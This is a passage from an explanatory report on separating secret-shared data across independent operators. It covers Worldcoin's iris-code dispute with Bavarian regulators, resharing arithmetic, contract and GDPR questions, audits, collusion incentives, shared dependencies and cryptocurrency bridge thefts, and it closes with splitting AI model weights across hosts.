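The two sides also disagreed about how much harm a stolen iris code could do. The foundation said that only an Orb and its own unpublished algorithm could link a code to a person. BayLDA answered that the algorithm was a slightly modified standard one, and that a sharp enough photograph could produce a code similar enough to identify someone.

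BayLDA's other main argument is that the shares are personal data whoever runs the servers, even if nobody ever combines them, because World uses them to recognise whether a particular person has registered before. The Estonian regulator had been more lenient in 2014, but the hosts in that study released only statistics. BayLDA did suggest that its view might change if an independent organisation processed some of the shares on its own authority. Universities that only follow World's instructions would not meet that condition.

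BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) announced the outcome on 19 December 2024. BayLDA reprimanded the foundation for having stored unsplit codes until May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to:

- delete the codes and shares it had collected through Worldcoin Europe's activities between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024;
- obtain people's explicit consent before storing their shares and comparing newcomers with them;
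- let people have their shares deleted;
- stop these comparisons until it met the requirements on consent and deletion.

The foundation faced a 50,000-euro penalty for each of these orders it failed to carry out, with codes and shares counted separately. BayLDA left the security of the split system to be examined later.

World appealed immediately and replied, according to BeInCrypto, that the findings "largely pertain to outdated operations and technologies". This reasonably answers the criticism of the first operators, but changing operators does not resolve whether people consented or can have their data deleted. The deadlines start only once the decision is final, so an appeal can postpone them.

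Other authorities objected to the collection itself, which splitting the codes afterwards does not address. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024) reports that the city's privacy regulator found the face and iris scans excessive. Spain had suspended the project's data collection in March 2024, according to the law firm Letslaw.

### Replacing an operator without rebuilding the codes

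Over many years, operators will close, lose interest or lose people's trust. Anyone who keeps split data that long, whether iris codes or AI model weights, needs a way to move the shares without reassembling the data.

The usual method is for each old server to split its own share again. Suppose two old servers hold 40 and 58, which add up to 1 modulo 97. One hides 40 on a line with a slope of 12, and the other hides 58 on a line with a slope of 9. Each sends one point on its line to each of three new servers, which add what they receive:

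| | New server 1 | New server 2 | New server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of 40 | 52 | 64 | 76 |
| Piece of 58 | 67 | 76 | 85 |
| New share modulo 97 | 22 | 43 | 64 |

The new shares lie on a line that starts at 1, so any two of them determine the value. No server saw both 40 and 58. With a threshold of two out of three, two servers can also create new shares without the third, so a bankrupt or uncooperative operator cannot block its own replacement.

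World needed a step of this kind to move from two servers to three. Least Authority reviewed the program for this step and found no problems, but asked World to document how it works. It also recommended encrypting and authenticating the messages sent during the move, and later marked that recommendation as resolved.

The old shares remain dangerous after a move, because 40 and 58 still add up to 1. If Tools for Humanity and Worldcoin Europe both kept their shares from 2024, they could rebuild the codes of everyone registered at the time without help from Nethermind or a university. Destroying every copy of either company's set, including backups, would prevent this. Biometric Update does not mention whether either company has done so.

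### Thefts years apart

Shamir's safeguard against a thief who takes one share this year and another years later was to replace the shares with fresh ones for the same secret. The servers can refresh their shares in this way by adding points from a random line that starts at zero. With a slope of 30, the result would be:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 22 | 43 | 64 |
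| Added | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| New share modulo 97 | 52 | 6 | 57 |

The hidden value is still 1, but combining server 1's old share, 22, with server 2's new share, 6, gives 38. A thief who took the 22 before the refresh can no longer use it, unless server 2 kept its old share, 43. Each server contributes a random line, and the servers add the lines together so that no single server knows the slope. Bloemen and colleagues do not describe regular refreshes of the stored codes. Replacing the operators has a similar effect, but only when a replacement takes place.

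World calls its system "quantum secure". That fairly describes the stored shares, because no computer can work out a value from one share. But in the version that Least Authority audited, the shares travelled to the servers under an ordinary type of public-key encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Someone who recorded the messages to two servers could decrypt them once such a computer exists, and refreshing the stored shares would not prevent this.

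### Proving that old copies are gone

When World introduced the split system, the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had securely deleted the old iris codes. BayLDA could not verify this, so it ordered the codes deleted as a precaution. The foundation had given BayLDA two dates for the deletion, 8 May and 15 May 2024.

The foundation told BayLDA that people could delete their own codes from 2 April to 8 May 2024. After splitting the codes, it argued that it had no duty to delete the shares, so a measure meant to improve privacy reduced people's control over their data. World also has a practical reason to keep the shares, because someone banned from a service could otherwise have their shares deleted, register again and return.

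The threshold determines how many operators must cooperate in a deletion. In the Estonian student study, reading the stored data required all three hosts' shares, so Cybernetica could argue that its own deletion was enough. With a threshold of two out of three, two servers must destroy every copy of their shares, because any two remaining shares can rebuild the code. A lower threshold makes it easier to replace a lost operator, but people who want their data deleted must trust more operators to do it.

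## Binding operators by contract, audit, open code and public promise

*Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, 2021), an early draft of DAP, states that if all the aggregators collude, "none of the properties of the system hold". It puts this case outside the threat model, which leaves others to prevent such collusion.

The draft suggests repeating the sum with different groups of aggregators and comparing the answers to catch an aggregator that falsifies its totals. Five aggregators can form ten pairs. If one always falsifies its totals, the four pairs that include it give wrong answers, while the other six agree and so reveal which aggregator is at fault. But any of the ten pairs could then collude to read the data, instead of only one. The comparison also cannot catch an aggregator that adds correctly but keeps a copy of its shares.

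Against that risk, people who arrange a separation have four other instruments:

| | What it can require | What it can detect | Who can enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Almost any conduct | Nothing by itself | The parties, and the people whose data it is if the contract lets them sue | Negotiation and lawyers |
| Audit | Access controls, logs, deletion routines | Weak controls, and any disclosure that left a record | Whoever can end the contract | Fees and staff time, every year |
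| Open code | A particular program | A different program, if the server can prove what it runs | Clients that refuse to send data | Engineering, special hardware, slower updates |
| Public promise | Whatever the operator is willing to say | Nothing by itself | Customers, the press, sometimes a regulator | Little, until someone breaks it |

### Clauses that keep shares apart

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, has suggested contract terms for companies that send personal data outside the European Economic Area. The terms in EDPB (2021) cover notice of official demands, challenges to those demands, inspections and compensation. Many of them also suit a system that splits data between operators. The draft clauses in this table adapt those terms and add others that such a system needs. A lawyer would have to fit the clauses to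 national law.

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Shares and logs | The operator gives no share, decryption key or identifying log to anyone who holds, or could obtain, another share of the same data. |
| Legal demands | The operator gives notice before it complies with a demand, unless the law forbids this. It challenges any demand it has grounds to challenge, asks the court to suspend it meanwhile, and hands over only what the law requires. |
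| Staff | Nobody has administrative access to more than one operator's server. Staff who leave lose their access the same day. |
| Deletion | The operator destroys its shares, backups and old keys by an agreed date, after the customer has had time to check the results. It never returns shares to the customer or to another operator. |
| Change of ownership | Before a sale or merger that would put two shares under common control, the operator moves its shares to an independent successor or destroys them. |
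| Right of action | The people whose data it is may sue any operator that breaks these terms, for a fixed sum each. Neither the operators nor the customer can waive this right. |

The ban on returning shares departs from ordinary practice. The EDPB would let a company recover the data it sent abroad, which is harmless if that company could already read it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a customer choose between deletion and return when a contractor finishes its work. But if ISRG returned its shares to Mozilla, Mozilla could read every report they came from. An operator that copies a standard contract may therefore promise to return its shares, which would defeat the separation.

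Someone other than the operators needs the right to sue, because two operators who collude have both broken the contract and neither is likely to sue the other. In the Estonian student study, the hosts promised the education ministry that they would not collude. The ministry ran no server, so it could have enforced the promise without exposing a breach of its own. The clause sets a fixed sum because people often cannot prove how much a leak harmed them.

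The EDPB also suggests having operators certify that they have built no back doors and that no law requires them to build one or hand over their keys. If an operator cannot certify this, the customer is warned before sending any data.

### Court orders in one country or two

A contract does not bind a court or an intelligence service. The EDPB gives the example of section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires companies subject to it to hand over data in their "possession, custody or control", possibly along with the decryption keys. A company can control a server abroad, so two data centres in different countries may give little protection if the same company runs both.

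A court that could order two operators in its own country to produce their shares will find this harder if one of them is abroad. In the opening example, it can get the first client's 40 from the local operator but may need help from foreign authorities to get the 58. Those authorities may refuse or apply a stricter test, but they may also agree, particularly within the EU, where courts regularly help each other gather evidence in criminal cases.

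The EDPB accepts splitting as effective protection for exported data only under strict conditions:

- Each part goes to a separate operator in a different jurisdiction.
- No part identifies anyone, even to authorities that add what they already know.
- The protocol withstands operators that actively depart from it.
- No country's authorities have the power to obtain all the parts, and there is no evidence that the authorities cooperate to do so.

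Several of the deployments would fail the EDPB's conditions. Mozilla and ISRG are both American, and all the hosts in the Estonian studies were Estonian. World's three universities are in Germany, South Korea and the United States, but the protocol that Least Authority audited had only semi-honest security. The EDPB wrote the conditions for data leaving Europe, so they are not a legal minimum for every split system, but they are still a good test for one whose users fear a government.

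An authority may also order an operator to keep a demand secret. Where the law allows it, the EDPB suggests that the operator publish a "warrant canary", a signed statement that it has received no demand, at least every 24 hours. If the statements stop, the other operator has reason to suspect an order. It could then delete its own shares early if the contract permits this and it has received no order itself, since deleting the data after an order arrives may be a crime. The EDPB also suggests requiring several signatures, or having someone in another country sign, to make it harder to force an operator to publish false statements.

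### Who is responsible under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data. Joint controllers make these decisions together, and a processor processes data on a controller's behalf. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains that a controller need not have access to the data, and that the wording of a contract does not always determine who the controller is. A company that commissions a private sum can therefore be the controller even if it sees only the total.

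The second operator is probably a processor if it just runs the software as the company asks, but it may be a joint controller if it helps to decide what to measure and why.

The role of processor conflicts with the reason for having a second operator. A processor has to follow the controller's instructions, but the second operator is there to refuse an instruction to hand over its shares. The contract should therefore state from the start that the controller cannot give that instruction.

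### Whether a lone share is personal data

If the second operator's shares are not personal data, the GDPR does not apply to them while that operator holds them. The closest ruling is *EDPS v SRB*, from 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking the codes to people. Some of the people who had commented complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

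The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) summarises the ruling that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that sends it but not for the one that receives it. In the full judgment, the court says this applies only if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify people in another way, such as by comparing the data with other records.

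A method of identification counts if the recipient has a legal way to get the missing information from someone else, but not if the law forbids the method or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A contractual ban on pooling shares is therefore helpful evidence, but the court referred to prohibition by law, and the parties to a contract can change its terms.

The judges did not consider secret sharing. Applied to shares, their reasoning suggests these answers:

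| Situation | Is the share personal data? |
|---|---|
| The company that commissioned the sum holds it | Probably yes |
| A processor holds it for that company | Probably yes |
| An independent operator holds it, without names or network addresses and with no way to get the other share | Probably not for that operator |
| An operator gives it to someone who holds the other share | Yes, for that transfer and whatever the recipient does next |

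Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes, reports that draft EDPB guidelines treat a controller and its processors alike and make an exception only for an independent recipient. In 2017 Siil expected analysts who used Sharemind to be processors working with anonymous data, a combination that would be hard to defend under the draft guidelines.

An independent operator may therefore have fewer legal duties than a dependent one. If its shares are not personal data, the GDPR does not require it to protect them, report their theft or delete them, so the contract has to impose those duties. If the operator colluded, the GDPR would apply, because the combined shares would reveal personal data.

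The court held that a company that collects people's data must still tell them about potential recipients at the time of collection, even if those recipients could not identify anyone. World could cite the ruling to challenge BayLDA's view that iris shares are personal data no matter who holds them. But that argument would help independent operators more than World, which decides what the comparisons are for.

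EU lawmakers may still change these rules. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) quotes a European Commission proposal under which data would not become personal for its holder just because a later recipient could identify someone. An operator could then treat its share as non-personal even if a future buyer already held the other share. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal narrows the definition of personal data further than the court did.

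The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. According to Lewis Silkin, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add an article on when coded data counts as personal. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* makes clear that this is a negotiating position, so operators cannot rely on it yet.

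### What an auditor can see

An auditor can check who has access to a server, where the operator keeps its keys and whether its deletion routine works. The EDPB recommends short-notice inspections by inspectors the customer chooses. The inspections should also cover subcontractors, which for many operators would include a cloud company.

The EDPB also recommends access logs that nobody can secretly alter. One way to make them is to store a hash with each entry. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so if someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The operator regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, so it cannot change an old entry and recalculate the later fingerprints without the outsider noticing.

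This shows that nobody has edited the log, but not that it recorded every access. Server B in the opening example must read its shares (58, 84 and 21) to add them up, so the log records that the summing program read them. The log may look the same if the program also writes the shares to a hidden file, or if an administrator copies the whole disk through the cloud company's control panel. Someone could later combine that copy with server A's shares on a computer the auditor doesn't know about.

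An auditor may find such a copy by luck or with a witness's help, but finding none does not prove that none exists. Even a perfect inspection gives little assurance about what the operator will do a month later.

Logs can also leak information. The EDPB suggests sending them to the customer, but a relay's logs may contain the network addresses that the customer must not see. An independent auditor should receive the logs instead.

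The reviews by Least Authority, NCC Group and the Estonian Finance Ministry's IT centre mainly covered the technology. None tested whether operators kept their shares or keys apart once the system was in use.

### From published code to the running server

Published source code lets outsiders look for flaws and back doors in a program, but an operator may run a different program. A reproducible build partly addresses this problem because anyone who compiles the source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file and can compare it with the file the operator received. In the Estonian student study, a reproducible build would have let the IT centre check the programs that Cybernetica had compiled.

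Remote attestation extends the check to a running server:

1. A chip in the server calculates a fingerprint of the program when it starts.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.
4. If they match, the client encrypts the share for that server. If they don't, it sends nothing.

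Contracts and audits usually address a breach after it happens, but a client can prevent one by refusing to send its share, without anyone having to sue or prove a loss.

However, attestation covers only the machine that answers the client. If the operator has a copy of the server's private key, it can decrypt the same shares on a second machine running other software. To prevent this, the approved program has to create the key inside protected hardware and keep it there, so that even the operator cannot read its own shares. This protection depends on the hardware being sound. Updates also take longer, because someone has to examine and approve each new version, including urgent security fixes.

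### When reputation deters collusion

Mozilla relies on ISRG's reputation to keep the Firefox shares apart. Regulators may sometimes be able to enforce such public promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead people about privacy, but its authority generally does not extend to non-profits such as ISRG.

Reputation deters collusion only if others are likely enough to discover it and the damage would exceed what the data is worth. Suppose two operators could combine their shares into data worth 2 million euros to one of them. If the public found out, that operator would lose 30 million euros in business and the other would lose 10 million. All these numbers are invented. The second operator has no use for the data, but the first can pay for its help, so their losses count together. Collusion pays if

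value of the data > chance of discovery × combined loss.

With a 2 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.02 × 40 million, or 0.8 million euros. That leaves the two operators 1.2 million to share. They break even at a 5 percent chance. The table compares ways to change the result:

| | Chance of discovery | Combined loss | Expected loss | Expected profit from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
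| Reputation alone | 2% | €40 million | €0.8 million | €1.2 million |
| Plus an €80 million penalty that one operator owes the other | 2% | €40 million | €0.8 million | €1.2 million |
| Plus an €80 million penalty that an operator owes the users | 2% | €120 million | €2.4 million | −€0.4 million |
| No penalty, but better detection | 6% | €40 million | €2.4 million | −€0.4 million |

A penalty that one colluding operator owes the other has no effect because it only moves money between them. The penalty in World's early contracts, payable to its own foundation, had a similar flaw. Even a penalty owed to users deters an operator only up to the amount it could pay, which for a small non-profit may be far below 80 million euros.

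Nobody has measured how likely collusion is to be discovered in these deployments, and the likelihood depends on what the operators do with the data. If a company uses combined records to target customers, outsiders may find traces of it. If the company only studies the records internally, the misuse may be discovered only if an employee reports it, so an operator's contract should also protect whistle-blowers.

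The calculation also assumes that the organisations decide whether to collude. A dishonest employee at each operator might sell copies of its shares for 50,000 euros, and neither employee would bear their employer's loss of millions. Restricting who can copy shares reduces this risk more than the employer's reputation does.

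## Checking what nominally separate servers have in common

Two operators can both honor their contracts and still expose the data, because one stolen password or one faulty update may compromise both servers. Anything whose failure would compromise several servers at once is a common dependency. Finding these dependencies mostly involves asking each operator the same questions and comparing the answers.

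### What a shared weakness does to the odds

Suppose an intruder must break into two servers to get the data, and has a 1 percent chance of breaking into each while the servers hold the shares. If the two break-ins are independent, the intruder's chance of getting the data is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent.

Now suppose that one compromise in ten strikes both servers at once, for example through a flaw in software they share. Each server's 1 percent then consists of a 0.1 percent chance of a joint compromise and a 0.9 percent chance of a separate one. The chance of losing the data is

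0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) = 0.108%, or about 0.11%.

That is eleven times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the joint compromises. The same calculation for three servers gives:

| | All compromises are separate | A tenth strike every server |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, intruder needs both | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three servers, intruder needs any two | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three servers, intruder needs all three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

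If all compromises are separate, requiring a share from a third server makes the data a hundred times safer. If a tenth are joint, the third server adds hardly any safety, so the money would be better spent on removing the shared weakness. The 1 percent and the tenth are invented, and none of the operators described so far has published real figures.

### Seven layers and the evidence for each

The dependencies can be found by listing each server's operator and, beside it, the person or company responsible for each of the seven layers below, not a product or job title. Any name that appears beside enough servers to meet the threshold is a common dependency. It helps to follow each name one step further, because two hosting firms may rent from the same cloud and two companies may have the same parent.

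| Layer | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Client software | Who can release an update, and how outsiders can compare an installed copy with the published source | An operator can send selected users a different version |
| Key certification | The route by which each public key reaches the client, and a fingerprint of the key published by its owner | One party delivers both keys and nobody compares them with another source |
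| Server code and updates | Who wrote, compiled and approved the version now running | Both servers install the same release automatically |
| Cloud and administrators | The name on each cloud account, and everyone who can log in or reset a password | The same person or account appears twice |
| Funding | How much of each operator's income comes from the customer or the other operator | An operator could not afford to lose the customer |
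| Ownership | Company register entries for the operators, their parents and their directors | One owner or director can instruct both |
| Jurisdiction | Every country whose courts can give orders to the operator, its parent or its cloud company | One country's courts can reach enough shares |

The client almost always comes from a single supplier, so the check should cover whether that supplier also operates one of the servers or wants the data, and whether anyone would notice a harmful change. It should include settings as well as code. Apple and Google explain that in the exposure-notification analytics, phones received the strength of the noise along with the certificates for the aggregators' keys. Whoever delivers such a setting could reduce the noise without changing the code.

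An outsider can check the keys by installing a fresh copy of the client and comparing the keys it uses with the fingerprints the operators publish. Geoghegan describes a design for Divvi Up in which clients fetch each aggregator's key directly from that aggregator over an ordinary secure web connection. This removes the need for a special certificate authority like Apple's, although clients then rely on the authorities that certify websites. The design helps only if the client uses it, and Firefox instead takes both keys from its own preferences.

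Administrators are harder to check because access often outlasts the job it was for. Geoghegan writes of ISRG's work with its partners that "we decided to deploy the two aggregators" on different clouds. The "we" may mean all the partners, or it may mean that ISRG's engineers helped set up the National Cancer Institute's server, in which case an evaluator should ask when their access ended. Permissions that one operator's server has on the other's systems can also outlast their purpose, so each should have an owner and an end date.

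An evaluator can also test separation directly by having one operator shut down its server and asking the other operator and the software supplier to restart it. If the servers are separate, neither should be able to. The hosts in the Estonian student study unintentionally passed a similar test, since none of them could restart the others' servers.

Ownership and funding are the easiest things for an outsider to check, because they appear in company registers and annual accounts. Jurisdiction is also easy to establish, but how much it matters depends on whether the people who supply the data have reason to fear a government. The Danish growers were worried about a sugar company, so it was reasonable to have all three operators in one country.

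### Separately written programs that failed together

A second server program is expensive, and it may achieve less than the first column of the odds table indicates. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Engineers assumed that they did when they ran several versions of a program side by side and accepted the majority's answer.

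Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once the programs had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran them on a million more and compared every answer with that of a thoroughly tested 28th program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time.

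At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million test cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, and they failed together 325 times, compared with about two if their failures had been independent.

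The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others.

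Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs and does not mean that multiple versions never work. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Proponents of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. More testing may not settle the matter for very reliable software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require.

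The experiment is too optimistic in one respect when applied to servers that hold shares. It counted failures on the same randomly chosen input, but an intruder chooses the inputs and can attack the servers months apart, so a different flaw in each program is enough. Writing a second program is still worthwhile because the intruder must find two flaws instead of one, but multiplying the two programs' chances of failure does not give the risk.

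### One reviewed program or two weaker ones

Experts who can review this kind of software are scarce, so some engineers would rather have them all examine one program than divide them between two. Whether this is safer depends on how much the review achieves and how many flaws the two programs would share. Suppose a thorough review reduces the chance of a serious flaw in a shared program to 0.1 percent, while two programs reviewed less carefully have a 1 percent chance each. If a tenth of their flaws are common to both, the earlier arithmetic gives a 0.11 percent chance that both servers are vulnerable, about the same as with the shared program. If half are common, the chance is 0.5 percent, and the shared program is five times safer. If the review achieves little and the shared program also has a 1 percent chance of a flaw, the two separate programs are safer whether a tenth or half of their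 flaws are common.

The shared program also makes an accurate total more likely. Prio's total is right only if both servers work correctly. The chance that at least one server's program has a flaw is about 1.9 percent with two weaker programs and 0.1 percent with the shared one.

This argument works well for mistakes, and a small deployment with one well-reviewed code base has probably made the right choice. But it does little to address sabotage, because a supplier who delivers both servers' updates, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, can add a harmful change after the review. Operators who share a program can reduce this risk if each compiles the reviewed source itself and the second installs updates some days after the first. Urgent security fixes would then reach the second server late, unless the operators agree on an exception and on who may invoke it.

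A second program is easier to justify for data that must stay secret for decades. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models have made writing them much less expensive. However, two versions from the same model may contain the same mistakes, much as the students' versions did. Two programs that follow the same standard, such as DAP, would also share any error in it.

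### Separate keys under one person's control

The best-documented failures of separation happened at cryptocurrency companies. Many of these companies require several keys to move customers' money, or split one key into shares, so that no one person can take the money.

Multichain ran a bridge, a service that holds coins on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. According to the claimant in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Singapore High Court, 2024), Multichain's terms promised that MPC servers "incapable of one-person control" guarded the coins. Chinese police detained the chief executive on 21 May 2023. On 7 July, someone moved out more than 127 million dollars. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) reports that Multichain's team then said all the servers had been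 running under the chief executive's personal cloud account. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* adds that the people who normally approved transactions had lost their access.

Who took the money remains disputed. A person familiar with the company told DL News that the team had not planned an inside job. The court awarded Fantom about 2.2 million dollars, but Multichain did not take part in the case, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's version of events and made no finding on whether it was right. If the team's statement is accurate, anyone who asked for the name on the cloud account would have discovered the arrangement years earlier.

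The Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity, had nine validators holding signing keys, and moving money required signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that in November 2021 Axie DAO, a separate validator, allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf to cope with heavy demand. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 an intruder who had broken into Sky Mavis used that permission to obtain the fifth signature, and stole 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

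The threshold of five out of nine was less strict than it sounds because it counted keys rather than organisations. It nominally required two organisations, but one could meet it in practice. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis chose five because some validators' machines were failing to keep up, and that it raised the threshold to eight after the theft. The higher threshold protects better against thieves, but it also lets two offline validators block every withdrawal.

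Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost far more: $1.5 billion, in a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that several employees had to sign each transfer through Safe{Wallet}, a platform supplied by another organisation. Attackers compromised a computer belonging to one of the supplier's developers and got the signers to approve a disguised transaction. Bybit (2025) reports that investigators found no sign of a break-in in its own systems.

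The signers held separate keys, but they all relied on the same screen to see what they were signing. They could have checked the transaction independently on their hardware devices, but according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved it without verifying the full details there. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reports that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the supplier's source code, so reviewing that code would not have prevented the theft.

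Some bridges lack even nominal separation. TechTarget's *The KelpDAO $292M crypto hack* (2026) describes one that relied on a single verifier to confirm transfers. The supplier of the underlying system blamed KelpDAO for this choice, and KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was the supplier's default. An evaluator should therefore ask how a deployment is configured, regardless of what the product can do.

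We can't estimate from these cases how often separation fails for servers that compute on private data. A shared key to a billion dollars attracts far more capable thieves than a count of browser crashes does. The thieves also didn't need to read any secret. At Bybit, they only had to get honest people to approve one malicious transaction, whereas someone after private data has to obtain the shares or trick the servers into a calculation that reveals the data, such as a total that includes only one real person.

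Thefts of money also come to light. Ronin's loss was noticed after six days, when a user could not withdraw funds, and it could not have stayed hidden for long. Copying shares removes nothing, so it can go unnoticed. The lack of similar reports from the deployments in this field is therefore weak evidence that their servers were separate. A custodian who suspects a leak can also move the money to new keys, but a person's payroll or medical data cannot be made secret again once an intruder has read it.

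### The layers applied to nine deployments

In the table, "separate" means the main public accounts name no party common to enough servers, and "not public" means they leave the question open. Most of the deployments look most separate in ownership, which is also what their announcements tend to describe. They look less separate in the client, the keys and the server code, where one organisation is often involved in everything. Information about clouds and administrators is missing for Firefox and World, the two deployments still collecting sensitive data on a large scale, and a prospective partner should ask for it first.

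| Deployment | Client | Keys | Server code | Cloud and administrators | Funding | Ownership | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction, 2008 | SIMAP | Delivered by SIMAP | SIMAP | Three laptops on one network | SIMAP worked for free | Separate | Denmark |
| Estonian IT companies, 2011 | ITL's website | Not public | Cybernetica | One administrator | Hosts lent machines | Separate | Estonia |
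| Estonian student study, 2015 | Cybernetica | Signed with national ID cards | Cybernetica | Separate | Not public | State owned two of three | Estonia |
| Boston wage study | Boston University | Delivered by the university | Boston University | Amazon; Council's own computer | Council helped fund the university | Separate | Massachusetts |
| Exposure-notification analytics | Apple or Google | Certified by Apple | ISRG, apparently for both | Two clouds; administrators not public | Different payers | Separate | US |
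| Firefox telemetry | Mozilla | Set by Mozilla | Janus at ISRG; Mozilla's not public | Not public | Fees not public | Separate | US |
| Google's Aggregation Service on Amazon | Google | Google and Accenture | Google | Amazon | Google hired Accenture | Separate | US, at least for Google |
| iCloud Private Relay | Apple | Apple signs access tokens | Akamai built its own relay | Possible overlap at Akamai | Apple appears to pay | Separate | US |
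| World, since 2025 | World's Orb | Not public | World and its contractors | Not public | Not public | Separate | Several countries |

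## Deciding which arrangements carry over to model weights split across hosts

An AI developer could in principle use the same kind of separation to protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The developer would split the weights between several hosts so that no single host could copy the model, and the hosts would answer users' queries by MPC.

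*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that closely matches this proposal. The developer sends shares of the weights to three hosts, and the user sends them shares of the query. The hosts use replicated sharing with a threshold of two, work through the model layer by layer, and return the result to the user. The system has semi-honest security against one corrupt host.

Most of the work consists of multiplying weights by other numbers. Suppose a weight is 3 and the number it multiplies is 5. In arithmetic modulo 97, the hosts could hold these parts:

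| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the weight, 3 | 40 and 25 | 25 and 35 | 35 and 40 |
| Parts of the input, 5 | 20 and 50 | 50 and 32 | 32 and 20 |
| Host's contribution | 2 | 17 | 93 |

Host 1 calculates 40 × 20 + 25 × 20 + 40 × 50, which is 2 modulo 97, and the other hosts do the same with their own parts. The three contributions add up to 112, which is 15 modulo 97. Each host disguises its contribution with a random number and passes the disguised number to a neighbour. The random numbers cancel out when the contributions are added. The hosts then hold the 15 in the same form as the 3 and the 5, so they can use it in the next step.

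Several other steps are harder because they treat small, medium and large numbers differently, so the hosts have to find out which range a hidden number falls into. As in the Danish auction, comparing hidden numbers takes far more messages than adding them.

The hosts need to hide these intermediate numbers even if the developer doesn't mind them reading the queries, because a host that saw both the 5 and the 15 could divide one by the other to get the weight.

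### What one breach would give away

| | Danish auction | Firefox telemetry | World | Split weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What enough shares reveal | Growers' bids | Individual reports | Iris codes | The whole model |
| How long the secret matters | A few price negotiations | Depends on the measurement | A lifetime | Months commercially, perhaps years for misuse |
| Who is harmed | 1,229 growers | People who sent reports | Nearly 18 million people | The developer, and possibly anyone a misuser targets |
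| What limits the loss | Little | Deleting old batches | Little | Little |
| When the servers must work together | About 30 minutes per auction | Once per batch | At each registration | For every word of every answer |
| Who wants the output | Danisco and the growers' association | Mozilla | World | Paying users |

A thief who obtains both sets of shares for one batch of Firefox reports gets only that batch, provided the servers have deleted the shares for earlier batches. Hosts of a split model, however, use the same weights for every query and keep them for as long as the model is in service, so one successful theft yields the whole model.

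Adding noise to the weights doesn't protect them from theft either, because a model with slightly altered weights still works. This is why developers can round weights to fewer digits to save memory. Noise strong enough to make a stolen copy worthless would also ruin the original model's answers.

Secret sharing also does not prevent attacks that use the model's answers, and Dong and colleagues state that their system cannot defend against them. Someone can send many queries and train another model on the answers without obtaining any shares. A host can do this as an ordinary customer.

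Weights are easier to protect than Firefox reports in one respect. Mozilla chooses the organisation that is supposed to protect users from Mozilla, whereas a developer choosing hosts for its own weights would bear much of the loss from a bad choice, so it has good reason to choose carefully. It has less reason to guard against harm to outsiders, who have no say in the choice.

### Storing a trillion weights as shares

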